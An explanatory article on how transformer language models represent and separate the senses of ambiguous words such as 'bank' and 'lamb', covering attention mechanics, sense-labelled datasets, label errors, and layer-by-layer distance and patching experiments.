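# How language models separate the senses of ambiguous words

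## What a word sense is and how a transformer represents a word

Many words have more than one meaning, and readers use the rest of the sentence to tell which one the writer intends. In "The river burst its bank", "bank" means the edge of a river. In "The loan came from a bank", it means a business that lends money. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, must compute different numbers for "bank" in these two sentences, so that it predicts flooding as a likely topic after the first and interest rates after the second.

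Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer starts from the same list of numbers for "bank" in every sentence, so any separation between the word's meanings happens inside the network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, try to locate that separation. It is harder to tell whether the separation matters in practice, because a model might separate two meanings poorly by some measurement and still answer correctly.

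### Senses, homonyms and polysemes

A sense is one of the meanings a word can have, usually as a dictionary lists them. Much of the research on English takes its senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, use "bank" and "mouse" as examples of words with at least two senses. A river bank and a savings bank are unrelated to a modern speaker, which makes "bank" a homonym. The computer mouse was named after the animal, so "mouse" is a polyseme, a word with related senses. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, gives the subtler example of a book, which can fall on someone's toe or be heart-breaking, though only the physical object can fall. Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which sense a word has in a given sentence.

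The difference matters when judging a model. A reader who picks the wrong sense of a homonym misunderstands the sentence. With a polyseme, the reader can often leave the choice open. In "She bought a book", for example, the reader doesn't need to decide whether she bought the object or the text. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) draws this contrast from psycholinguistic research. Barely separating the two senses of "book" may therefore not be an error in a model.

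Penn's *Word sense disambiguation*, a set of course slides from the University of Toronto, reports that 79% of English words have a single sense in WordNet, but 84% of the word occurrences in the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, belong to words with more than one. The first figure depends on the dictionary, and in Longman's it is only 62%. Sense counts are partly the result of editors' decisions, so any experiment that relies on the counts also depends on those decisions.

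### From token to hidden state

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a starting embedding: a vector, or list of numbers, that training fixes once and for all. RoBERTa-base, a small open model from 2019, has 50,265 tokens with 768 numbers each, so one can picture every token as a point in a 768-dimensional space. (Such models also add a vector for the token's position in the text, which can be ignored here.)

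These starting embeddings already carry much of a word's meaning. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted RoBERTa-base's embeddings into 200 clusters by closeness and then read through them. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 whose members are clearly related in meaning, including body parts, clothing and words for smell. An ambiguous word still has only one embedding, and the one for "rock" lies somewhere between its geological and musical senses. Grindrod looked up its nearest neighbours in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and found "stone", "metal" and "pop" near the top of the list. Lower down, "punk" and "boulder" have identical scores.

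From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in RoBERTa-base. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer changes it in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out some rescaling) in essentially this form:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps add to the hidden state, so at any depth it equals the starting embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The original, ambiguous vector for "bank" remains a term in that sum at every layer, although later additions can outweigh or cancel it.

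Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, again twelve per layer in RoBERTa-base. A head multiplies every hidden state by three matrices, all learned in training, to produce a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. To update the token at position t, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token s (multiply matching entries, then add up). A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

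weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

In this formula, d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and r runs over all the tokens. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σ_s weight(t, s) v_s, and another matrix converts it to the size of the hidden state. Researchers say that token t attends to token s when weight(t, s) is large. The design does not determine which relationships between tokens a head's weights will reflect.

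The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. Each entry in the longer list is an MLP neuron, and its value on a given token is the neuron's activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments, has twelve layers with 3,072 neurons each.

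### Moving "bank" to two places

A two-dimensional toy model shows how attention can separate the senses of a word. The first number represents waterside things and the second represents money, though real embeddings have no such labelled axes. "River" is at (2, 0), "loan" is at (0, 2) and "bank" is between them at (1, 1). The model has one attention head, whose queries, keys and values are the hidden states themselves. We ignore the MLP and all other words.

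In "The river burst its bank", the head scores "bank" against "river" as 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, and "bank" against itself as 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The scores are equal, so each word gets a weight of one half. The output is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (1, 1), which is (1.5, 0.5). Adding this to the old hidden state of "bank" gives a new hidden state of (2.5, 1.5). With "loan" in place of "river", the same steps give "bank" a hidden state of (1.5, 2.5).

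The two vectors still point in similar directions because both sums contain the original (1, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.88. Another layer of the same kind separates them further. "River" attended only to itself in the previous layer, so its vector is now (4, 0). Its score against "bank" is 10, compared with 8.5 for "bank" against itself, so "river" receives about 74% of the weight.

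| Position of "bank" | With "river" | With "loan" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| After one layer | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.88 |
| After two layers | (6.1, 1.9) | (1.9, 6.1) | 0.56 |

A cue is a word that shows which sense of an ambiguous word is meant, such as "river" or "loan" near "bank". Many heads and neurons in a trained model contribute at once, so it takes experiments to find the ones that carry information from the cue.

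### What the architecture suggests about meaning

Philosophers of language have long argued over how much of what a word contributes to a sentence comes from a fixed meaning and how much from the occasion of use. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" seems true for some purposes and false for others. Semantic minimalists hold that the sentence still has a stable literal meaning, which speakers add to. Radical contextualists hold that a word's fixed meaning is never the right kind of thing to enter directly into what a speaker states.

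Grindrod argues that the transformer falls between minimalism and radical contextualism. The starting embedding behaves like a standing meaning and is the same kind of object as the final hidden state, which counts against radical contextualism. But attention changes the embedding almost every time, with no built-in limit on how, which is much closer to contextualism than minimalists would like. The clusters in RoBERTa-base give some support to the claim about embeddings, since they would be hard to explain if the starting embeddings were only placeholders.

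Grindrod points out the odd consequence that a transformer gives the homonym "bank" a single core vector, just as it does the polyseme "book". It seems natural to treat a polyseme as one core meaning that context adjusts, but a homonym as two separate dictionary entries. The whole argument also depends on the assumption, which Grindrod states openly, that a model's final vectors amount to interpretations of the words. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept the account of the mechanics and draw no conclusion about meaning.

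### Cues that come too late

In both sentences about "bank" above, the cue deliberately comes before the ambiguous word, because models of the GPT type can't attend to later tokens. They learn by predicting each next token from the ones before it, and attention to later tokens would reveal the token to be predicted. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) likens this to letting the model cheat. A causal mask prevents it. In *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) write the mask as minus infinity added to the score of every later token before the softmax, which makes that token's weight exactly zero.

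"The bank approved the loan" and "The bank slid into the river" are identical up to and including "bank". A left-to-right model of any size therefore gives "bank" the same hidden state in both sentences, at every layer. If that hidden state is closer to the financial sense, this is due to the training text and "The", not "loan". BERT learned to fill in blanked-out words using context on both sides, so it has no mask hiding later words, and "loan" can directly change the hidden state of "bank".

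GPT-2 can still interpret the sentence correctly, because tokens after "loan" can attend to both words and their hidden states can reflect the sense. But if experimenters measure a left-to-right model at the word "bank", before the cue appears, they will find the senses completely merged. That result doesn't show whether the model can separate them.

One way around the mask is to give the model the text twice and take the vectors from the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* on Mistral-7B, a left-to-right model with seven billion parameters. They built sentences that share a first half and differ in the second. In a single copy, the vectors for the shared half are identical because the mask hides the endings. In the second copy, those vectors were typically closer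 when the endings had the same meaning than when they did not, so information from the endings had reached the earlier words. Kukić and colleagues later fine-tuned seven left-to-right models to label individual tokens, for instance as parts of names. Averaged over four datasets, repeating the text worked better than removing the mask for all seven models, though for one the difference was only a tenth of a point. Neither team tested word senses directly, but the same mask prevents a left-to-right model from using later words to represent "bank".

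### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

Polysemy, a property of words, is easily confused with polysemanticity, a property of neurons. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts and changing that activation must affect the model's behaviour on both.

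When the test word is ambiguous, polysemy can look like polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron is active on "bank" in both the river sentence and the loan sentence. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that the neuron may be responding to the word "bank", which both sentences contain, even though it appears to represent two unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation for genuinely polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored in very small networks. It holds that a network represents more things than it has dimensions by giving each thing a direction, called a feature, and letting the directions overlap a little. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can hold three features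 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, reading along its direction gives the correct value, and reading along either of the others gives a negative number, which a ReLU (a function that sets negatives to zero) removes. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were active. The scheme works as long as features seldom occur together.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also have other causes. Shi and colleagues take two features on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and no information has been compressed. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons have been found in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and they still treat superposition in large language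 models as a hypothesis. Many researchers nonetheless work from this hypothesis and train sparse autoencoders to split activations into separate features.

Two kinds of test recur in this research. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the sense of "bank", from a model's activations. It can show that the information is present, though not that the model relies on it. Ablation addresses reliance: the experimenter removes or neutralises a component, often by fixing its activation at an average value, and observes what the model does without it. (Activation patching, a close relative, copies an activation from one run into another.)

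Senses of one word are entangled when a particular measurement of the model's activations fails to tell them apart, so a claim of entanglement has to state the measurement. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features that share a single dimension, where one raises the value by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. A linear readout, the kind most probes use, recovers at most half of each feature's variance. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99%. Both readouts use the same activations, so a linear probe that fails to separate the senses of "bank" would not by itself show that the model has lost the distinction.

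## Choosing ambiguous words, sentences and sense labels

To measure how well a model separates the senses of "bank", an experimenter needs sentences that someone has already sorted by sense. Dictionaries divide words into senses differently, so the same model can score well with one dictionary and poorly with another.

### How finely to divide a word

The dictionary WordNet 3.0 has 26,896 words with more than one sense, and the verbs among them average 3.57 senses, according to its statistics page, *wnstats*. Common words can have many more. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, count 41 senses for the verb "run", twelve of them for some kind of motion. The noun "star" has two senses for a celestial body, which differ only in whether the star is visible from Earth at night. Few readers would object if a model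 represented both in the same way.

Professional dictionaries draw coarser distinctions than WordNet. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, compared five of them on 100 ambiguous words and found an average of 3.24 groups of senses per word, against 4.44 in WordNet. Researchers often merge WordNet's senses into larger groups, but they have no agreed method. Loureiro and colleagues point out that one popular scheme, which groups senses by subject area, assigns some of the motion senses of "run" to different areas. Another scheme has only eight broad classes and treats "bank" mainly as a location, so it doesn't distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

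A dictionary can also lack the sense that a sentence needs. In one test sentence, the writer wishes that political leaders were "mute". WordNet's only available sense was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers who reviewed the sentence for Philippov and colleagues rejected that sense.

### Collections of labelled sentences

SemCor's annotators labeled 226,036 words in running text with their WordNet senses. In a sentence about "restricting" employee benefits, they chose the sense "place restrictions on; curtail", although WordNet's "place limits on (extent or access)" seems to fit at least as well. SemCor contains few examples of rare senses, and many don't appear at all.

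Loureiro and colleagues built CoarseWSD-20 to have clearer senses and more examples of each. It covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each, and each sense corresponds to a Wikipedia page. The sentences come from Wikipedia, where links to those pages show which sense the writer intended. "Java", for example, may link to the island or to the programming language. Each noun has about 1,670 sentences on average. When people were tested on 50 sentences per noun, they chose the right sense at least 96% of the time for 18 of the nouns, but 90% of the time for "bass" and 86% for "club". The sentences are often unevenly split between senses. "Bank" has 1,494 financial sentences and 68 about river banks, so a method that always answers "financial" would be right more than 95% of the time.

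Each of the 7,466 items in the Word-in-Context dataset, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) introduced in *WiC*, is a pair of sentences containing the same noun or verb. The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both, rather than to choose its sense from a list. For example, "bed" has different meanings in "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". The sentences are usage examples from WordNet and two other dictionaries, so the labels still come from dictionary senses. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose two senses were close neighbours in WordNet. People who saw no definitions agreed with the label on 80% of the remaining pairs, but on only 57% of a sample of the removed ones, where guessing would give about 50%.

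A yes/no question about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences doesn't tell the model how finely to divide the senses. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) give an example in which "club" means a social club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. The dataset labels both as an organised group, but a model may reasonably treat them as different senses. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on sentence pairs from CoarseWSD-20. The models gave the expected answer for 94% of the different-sense pairs but only 56% of the same-sense pairs. Listing the possible senses in the prompt raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0%, though some of that gain may come from the extra information the list gives about the word, not just from setting the level of detail.

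Zhou and colleagues also asked people to review 140 supposed errors on pairs with finer, WordNet-based senses. The reviewers judged the model correct in 76 cases and found that it had misunderstood the word in only 19. They had already read the model's explanation, which may have swayed them. Even so, a wrong answer on a yes/no test is weak evidence that a model has confused two senses.

### The "lamb" sentences in RAW-C

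Graded judgements avoid forcing every pair into "same" or "different". Trott and Bergen (2021) collected them for *RAW-C*, a set of 112 ambiguous words, 84 of them nouns and 28 verbs. Each word has two sentences for each of two senses, and usually only one word changes between the sentences. For "lamb", "She liked the marinated lamb" is about meat and "She liked the friendly lamb" is about the animal. If M1 and M2 are the two meat sentences and A1 and A2 the two animal sentences, there are six possible pairs:

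- The same-sense pairs are M1–M2 and A1–A2.
- The different-sense pairs are M1–A1, M1–A2, M2–A1 and M2–A2.

Six pairs for each of 112 words make 672 pairs. Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses of the word were on a five-point scale from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning", which Trott and Bergen number 0 to 4 and some later papers number 1 to 5. On the 0-to-4 scale, the median rating was 4 for same-sense pairs, 2 for different senses of a polyseme and 0 for different senses of a homonym. On average, each student's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the mean of the other students' ratings, so people largely agree on these judgements.

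The ratings can show differences that a yes/no label would hide. "Lamb" and "atmosphere" are both polysemes, but Trott and Bergen describe the two senses of "lamb" as closely related and the senses in "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere" as much less so. A model that places the two senses of "lamb" close together and those of "atmosphere" further apart may be matching human judgement well.

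The set still relies on dictionaries for its categories. Trott and Bergen called a word a homonym if Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary put its two meanings in separate entries, and a polyseme if they put them in one. The dictionaries differed on "drill". Neither distinguished the meaning of "novel" in "best-selling novel" from its meaning in "thick novel", so Trott and Bergen dropped "novel" and two other words like it.

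### Controls

Two hidden states for the same word can differ for many reasons besides the word's sense. A well-chosen set of sentences rules out the most likely of these other reasons.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Include same-sense pairs in different sentences | The model separates senses, when it only reacts to any change of wording |
| Put the cue before the word for left-to-right models | The model can't separate senses, when it has not yet seen the cue |
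| Match the positions of the word and the cue | The model responds to meaning, when it responds to position |
| Use the same tokens for the word every time | Context has separated the senses, when the starting embeddings already differed |
| Keep the part of speech the same | The model distinguishes senses, when it distinguishes nouns from verbs |

The "lamb" sentences show why same-sense pairs are needed. Changing "marinated" to "friendly" changes the sense of "lamb" from meat to animal and alters the word's hidden state. But changing "friendly" to "baby" also alters the hidden state, even though the sense stays the same. Only a larger difference in the first case suggests that the model is separating the two senses.

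RAW-C's verb pairs don't meet the control on cues, because the cue comes after the verb, as in "broke the promise". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, therefore used only the 504 noun pairs to study Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, which process each word without access to later ones. The "bed" pair from WiC has a similar weakness, since "river" comes after "bed".

In RAW-C's noun sentences, the cue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word. This keeps positions constant across the senses, but an attention head that always attends to the previous token would appear to be selecting cues. Rivière and Trott tested for this by inserting filler words between the cue and the noun, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere".

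Different forms of a word have different tokens, so their vectors differ before context has any effect. For example, one WiC pair contains "Justify the margins" and "The end justifies the means", where "justify" and "justifies" start from different embeddings. RAW-C avoids this by keeping the word's form the same across sentences. If the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, Rivière and Trott average the pieces' vectors.

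Part of speech matters when choosing words because a model could often use grammar alone to separate a noun from a verb, such as "play" the noun from "play" the verb, without representing much about their meanings. Loureiro and colleagues note that automatic taggers identify English parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy.

Sets as tightly controlled as RAW-C are small and use artificial sentences. Natural text is better for testing whether a result holds in ordinary use, but the topic, length and grammar of its sentences can all vary with the sense.

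### How accurate the models and the labels are

The most detailed recent figures come from Philippov and colleagues, who gave models a word in context and asked them to pick its sense from WordNet's list. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, differences too small to rank the models reliably. These scores are an upper limit on how well the models would do without the list.

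Small models do much worse on WordNet's senses. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 58.8%, less than the 61.6% from always picking the first sense listed. Coarser senses are easier for models of this size. On CoarseWSD-20, Zhou and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 picked the right sense 83% of the time, and 90% when it explained its reasoning first. A small model that does poorly on WordNet's senses may therefore still distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

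The high scores of the best models also depend on corrected labels. Philippov and colleagues started from 4,917 test items that other researchers had corrected in 2022. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged the 363 items on which at least six gave answers that differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item without seeing the existing label. When at least two chose the same sense, it became the item's label, which changed 211 labels. The team removed 56 other items because the lexicographers reached no majority or at least two found no suitable answer.

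| Labels used for scoring | GPT-5.5 | ConSeC (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| 2022 correction | 91.8% | 84.2% |
| 2026 correction | 95.6% | 84.9% |

Each column shows the scores for one fixed set of answers on the same 4,861 items. ConSeC is an older system trained specifically for disambiguation. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 14.6% of the items according to the original labels and 4.4% according to the newest, so about 70% of its apparent errors disappeared when people corrected the labels.

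The procedure favours language models to some extent, because the lexicographers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 had disputed it. The review screen also highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the models had found plausible. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. That makes a bias towards GPT-5.5 in particular less likely, but models from different companies can share tendencies. Nobody has checked a random sample of the 4,554 labels the lexicographers did not review, but five model families outside the flagging panel unanimously disputed only 16 of those labels.

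Experts also often disagree about the difficult items. All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 flagged items. In a sentence about a court ruling, for instance, two took "evidence" in its everyday sense and one in its legal sense. When the team merged WordNet's senses into coarser ones, full agreement rose to 63.1%. Merging senses always makes agreement easier, but none of 1,000 random mergers of the same size raised it as much.

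On the 307 flagged items that stayed in the test, the three leading models scored 65% to 68% with WordNet's senses and about 87% with coarser ones. The coarse grouping belongs to Glite, the company where most of the team works, but the models also scored between 78% and 81% with three public groupings. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore lies in distinctions that experts draw inconsistently. Some of it is still model error, because with WordNet's senses the models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another.

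Labels used for training have similar problems. When GPT-5.5 relabelled all of SemCor, it disagreed with the original annotators on 21.3% of the words, and on about 30% of the verbs. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B disagreed at almost the same rates. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong, so Philippov and colleagues retrained three older systems on GPT-5.5's labels. All three improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points, even on the original human test labels. The improvement came entirely from words used in a sense other than WordNet's first, which suggests that SemCor's annotators chose the first sense too often. A probe trained on SemCor's original labels may learn the same tendency, and some of its apparent failures to separate senses may be mistakes in the labels.

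## Measuring the distance between two senses, layer by layer

With labelled sentences, an experimenter can run a model on "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", save the hidden state of "lamb" after every layer, and calculate the distance between the two vectors. The distance starts at about zero, because both vectors begin as the same embedding, and then rises. The last layers are harder to interpret, because in several models the two vectors move closer together again while the model's next-word predictions become more different.

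### Cosine distance and the narrow cone

Most of this research uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for ignoring vector length, which is that length varies with a word's frequency and its position in the text, not just with its meaning.

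One distance between two occurrences means little without others to compare it with, so the toolkit that Marques and colleagues built calculates a silhouette score. For each occurrence, a is its average distance to occurrences in the same group and b is its average distance to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If these averages are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.33. If they are equal, the score is zero, however large they are. The groups in this toolkit are Wikipedia subject areas, such as physics and finance for "current". These are easy to obtain but are an imperfect substitute for sense labels.

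Cosine distance can also mislead because hidden states don't spread out evenly in all directions. They tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a property researchers call anisotropy. Suppose two unrelated words have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their distance is 1. Now suppose the model gives every word a third number, always 10. The vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and the distance between them drops to about 0.01. Cosine distance now makes the words look like near-synonyms, even though they are as easy to tell apart as before.

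Subtracting the average vector of many words removes most of what they all share. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) applies this correction to token embeddings and shows that anisotropy varies greatly between models. Among six recent large models, GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much as the next. Another correction subtracts the typical similarity between randomly chosen words. Without some correction, distances are hard to compare across models, or across layers of one model, because the cone's width can vary from layer to layer.

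Much of the early work measured BERT. In 2019, Reif and colleagues plotted its vectors for ambiguous words and found clear clusters for different senses. They also found signs that the intermediate layers represented senses best, which Loureiro and colleagues later confirmed. A simple classifier that averaged BERT's vectors for each sense worked well with only three example sentences per sense. Left-to-right models can behave differently. According to Marques and colleagues' summary, *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, 2024) found that higher layers capture word meaning better in models trained to fill in blanks, such as BERT, whereas in Llama-2, a left-to-right model with 32 layers, word meaning was clearest at around layers 6 to 8.

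### From a hidden state to a predicted word

A model's final step turns a hidden state into a prediction. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the hidden state from an earlier layer to give a rough estimate of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

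To compare the predictions for two sentences, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

where i runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. It has no upper limit, and it becomes very large when Q gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under P. For example, if P gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and Q reverses them, the divergence is 1.76.

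Two hidden states can be very close in cosine distance and still lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the final hidden state of "bank" is (10, 1) in a sentence about money and (10, −1) in one about a river. The model can predict only two next words, "account", whose output row is (0, 3), and "erosion", whose output row is (0, −3).

| | Money sentence: (10, 1) | River sentence: (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|
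| Logit of "account" | 3 | −3 |
| Logit of "erosion" | −3 | 3 |
| Probability of "account" | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Probability of "erosion" | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The cosine similarity of the two states is 99/101, or 0.98, so their cosine distance is only 0.02. The large first number makes the angle small but doesn't affect the predictions, because both output rows have a zero there. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 6. Conversely, the states (10, 1) and (−10, 1) point in nearly opposite directions but give identical predictions.

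The KL divergence also depends on the length of the state vectors. Doubling both, to (20, 2) and (20, −2), doubles the KL divergence to about 12 but leaves the cosine distance at 0.02.

### Distances and predictions in three models

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured both quantities in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have 12, 28 and 64 layers. Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms and 86 to 94 pairs with polysemes that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse". They took the hidden state at the ambiguous word and grouped the layers into early, middle and late. The cosine distances for homonyms were as follows (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

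| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models the distance is largest in the middle layers and then falls, but the KL divergence between the logit-lens predictions keeps rising. In GPT-2 it goes from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. For the larger models, some of the late values were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the values instead, and the average rank also rose at each stage. Polysemes gave almost the same pattern as homonyms, with distances of 0.064, 0.188 and 0.153 at the same three stages in GPT-2.

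Scott and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the predictions differ most exactly where the distance is smallest. The late distance is well above the early one in GPT-2, slightly above it in Qwen and about equal to it in Llama. The distance also rises again in Qwen's last layer, to 0.50.

They did not correct the distances for the narrow cone. They argue that the cone is unlikely to have produced the peak, because earlier research found that the hidden states of left-to-right models crowd together most in the middle layers, which should make distances there smaller. The argument is reasonable, but a corrected measurement would be better.

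The size of the KL divergence is more doubtful. A value of 16.45 means that the words a model predicts in one sentence are, on a geometric average, about 14 million times less likely in the other. A gap that large seems implausible for GPT-2's predictions of the word after "bank". Transformers of this kind normalise the final hidden state to a standard scale before multiplying it by the output matrix. Scott and colleagues describe the multiplication but mention no normalisation. If they left it out, the divergence would grow with the length of the hidden state, as in the doubled example above. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so some of the rise in divergence could then come from length rather than a sharper distinction between the senses.

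### Sense or just context?

The sentences include no pairs like RAW-C's "friendly lamb" and "baby lamb", in which the context changes but the word keeps its sense. As a control, Scott and colleagues instead measured the distance between occurrences of an unambiguous word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They did this only for Llama.

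| Median distance in Llama-3.2-3B | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms in two senses | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same words in reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

The homonyms are much further apart at every layer, so word order alone doesn't explain their separation. But reordering keeps almost all the words in the sentence, whereas the two sentences for a homonym usually share few words. This change of vocabulary could account for much of the remaining difference.

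The control distances also peak in the middle layers, although the control words don't change sense. Subtracting the median control distances from the median homonym distances removes the peak and leaves the largest difference in the early layers. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that distances in Llama may rise and fall across the layers with any change of context.

The position of the cue causes another problem. In "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the cue comes after "bank", so the distance at "bank" reflects only the difference between "The" and "I need to go to the". "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen", so the distance at "pen" must be zero in every layer.

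Scott and colleagues kept a pair for this experiment only if the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions was above 0.5. The "pen" pair passed this test in all three models, which would be impossible if the team had compared the predictions at "pen". They must have compared them at a later word, so passing the test does not guarantee that a model had any information about the sense at the position where they measured the distance.

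Other research gives some evidence that the separation in deep layers isn't just context carried over from earlier words. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) compared two uses of the same word in six models and estimated how much of the difference could be predicted from the preceding context alone. A quarter of the way through the OPT-BabyLM models, the context explained up to 44% of the difference. By the deepest layer, it explained only a small part in all six models. The rest depended on how the model combined the context with that particular word, though this doesn't show that the difference is one of sense.

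It is also unclear why the distance falls in late layers. Hidden states there might encode the word's identity more strongly, which would make any two occurrences of "bank" more similar. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), probes identified the input token easily from early hidden states and less well from the middle layers, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) reports that information about the word's identity weakens with depth. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa found that the share of similarity due to the word's form fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, with only a small rise in between. Alternatively, the late layers may drop information the model no longer needs to predict the next token.

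### Swapping hidden states between sentences

Distances are only measurements, so Scott and colleagues also intervened with activation patching. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on sentence A and save the hidden state of the ambiguous word at one layer.
2. Run the model on sentence B, and at the same layer replace the word's hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
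4. Compare the new prediction with the ones that the model makes for A and B without any patch.

They repeated this for every layer and in both directions. The two sentences had to have the ambiguous word at the same position, which left 66 to 86 pairs of homonyms and 25 to 36 pairs of polysemes per model. Their simplest measure is the share of the ten likeliest next tokens that match those of the sentence from which the patch came. For homonyms, the results in the two directions were:

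| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.79, 0.77 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28, 0.34 | 0.73, 0.78 | 0.95, 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.95, 0.95 |

Early patches may have had almost no effect, because the selection rules allowed pairs that already shared up to 40% of their top tokens. In an early layer, the hidden state is still mostly the word's starting embedding, which is the same in both sentences, and later layers can read the original context again.

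A second measure, swap effectiveness, is the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions divided by the divergence between the patched prediction and the source sentence's prediction. A value above 1 means the patched prediction is closer to the source's prediction than to the original. In late layers, typical values for homonyms were about 600 to 1,300. Scott and colleagues take this as causal evidence that late hidden states still carry the distinction between senses, even though those states have moved closer together.

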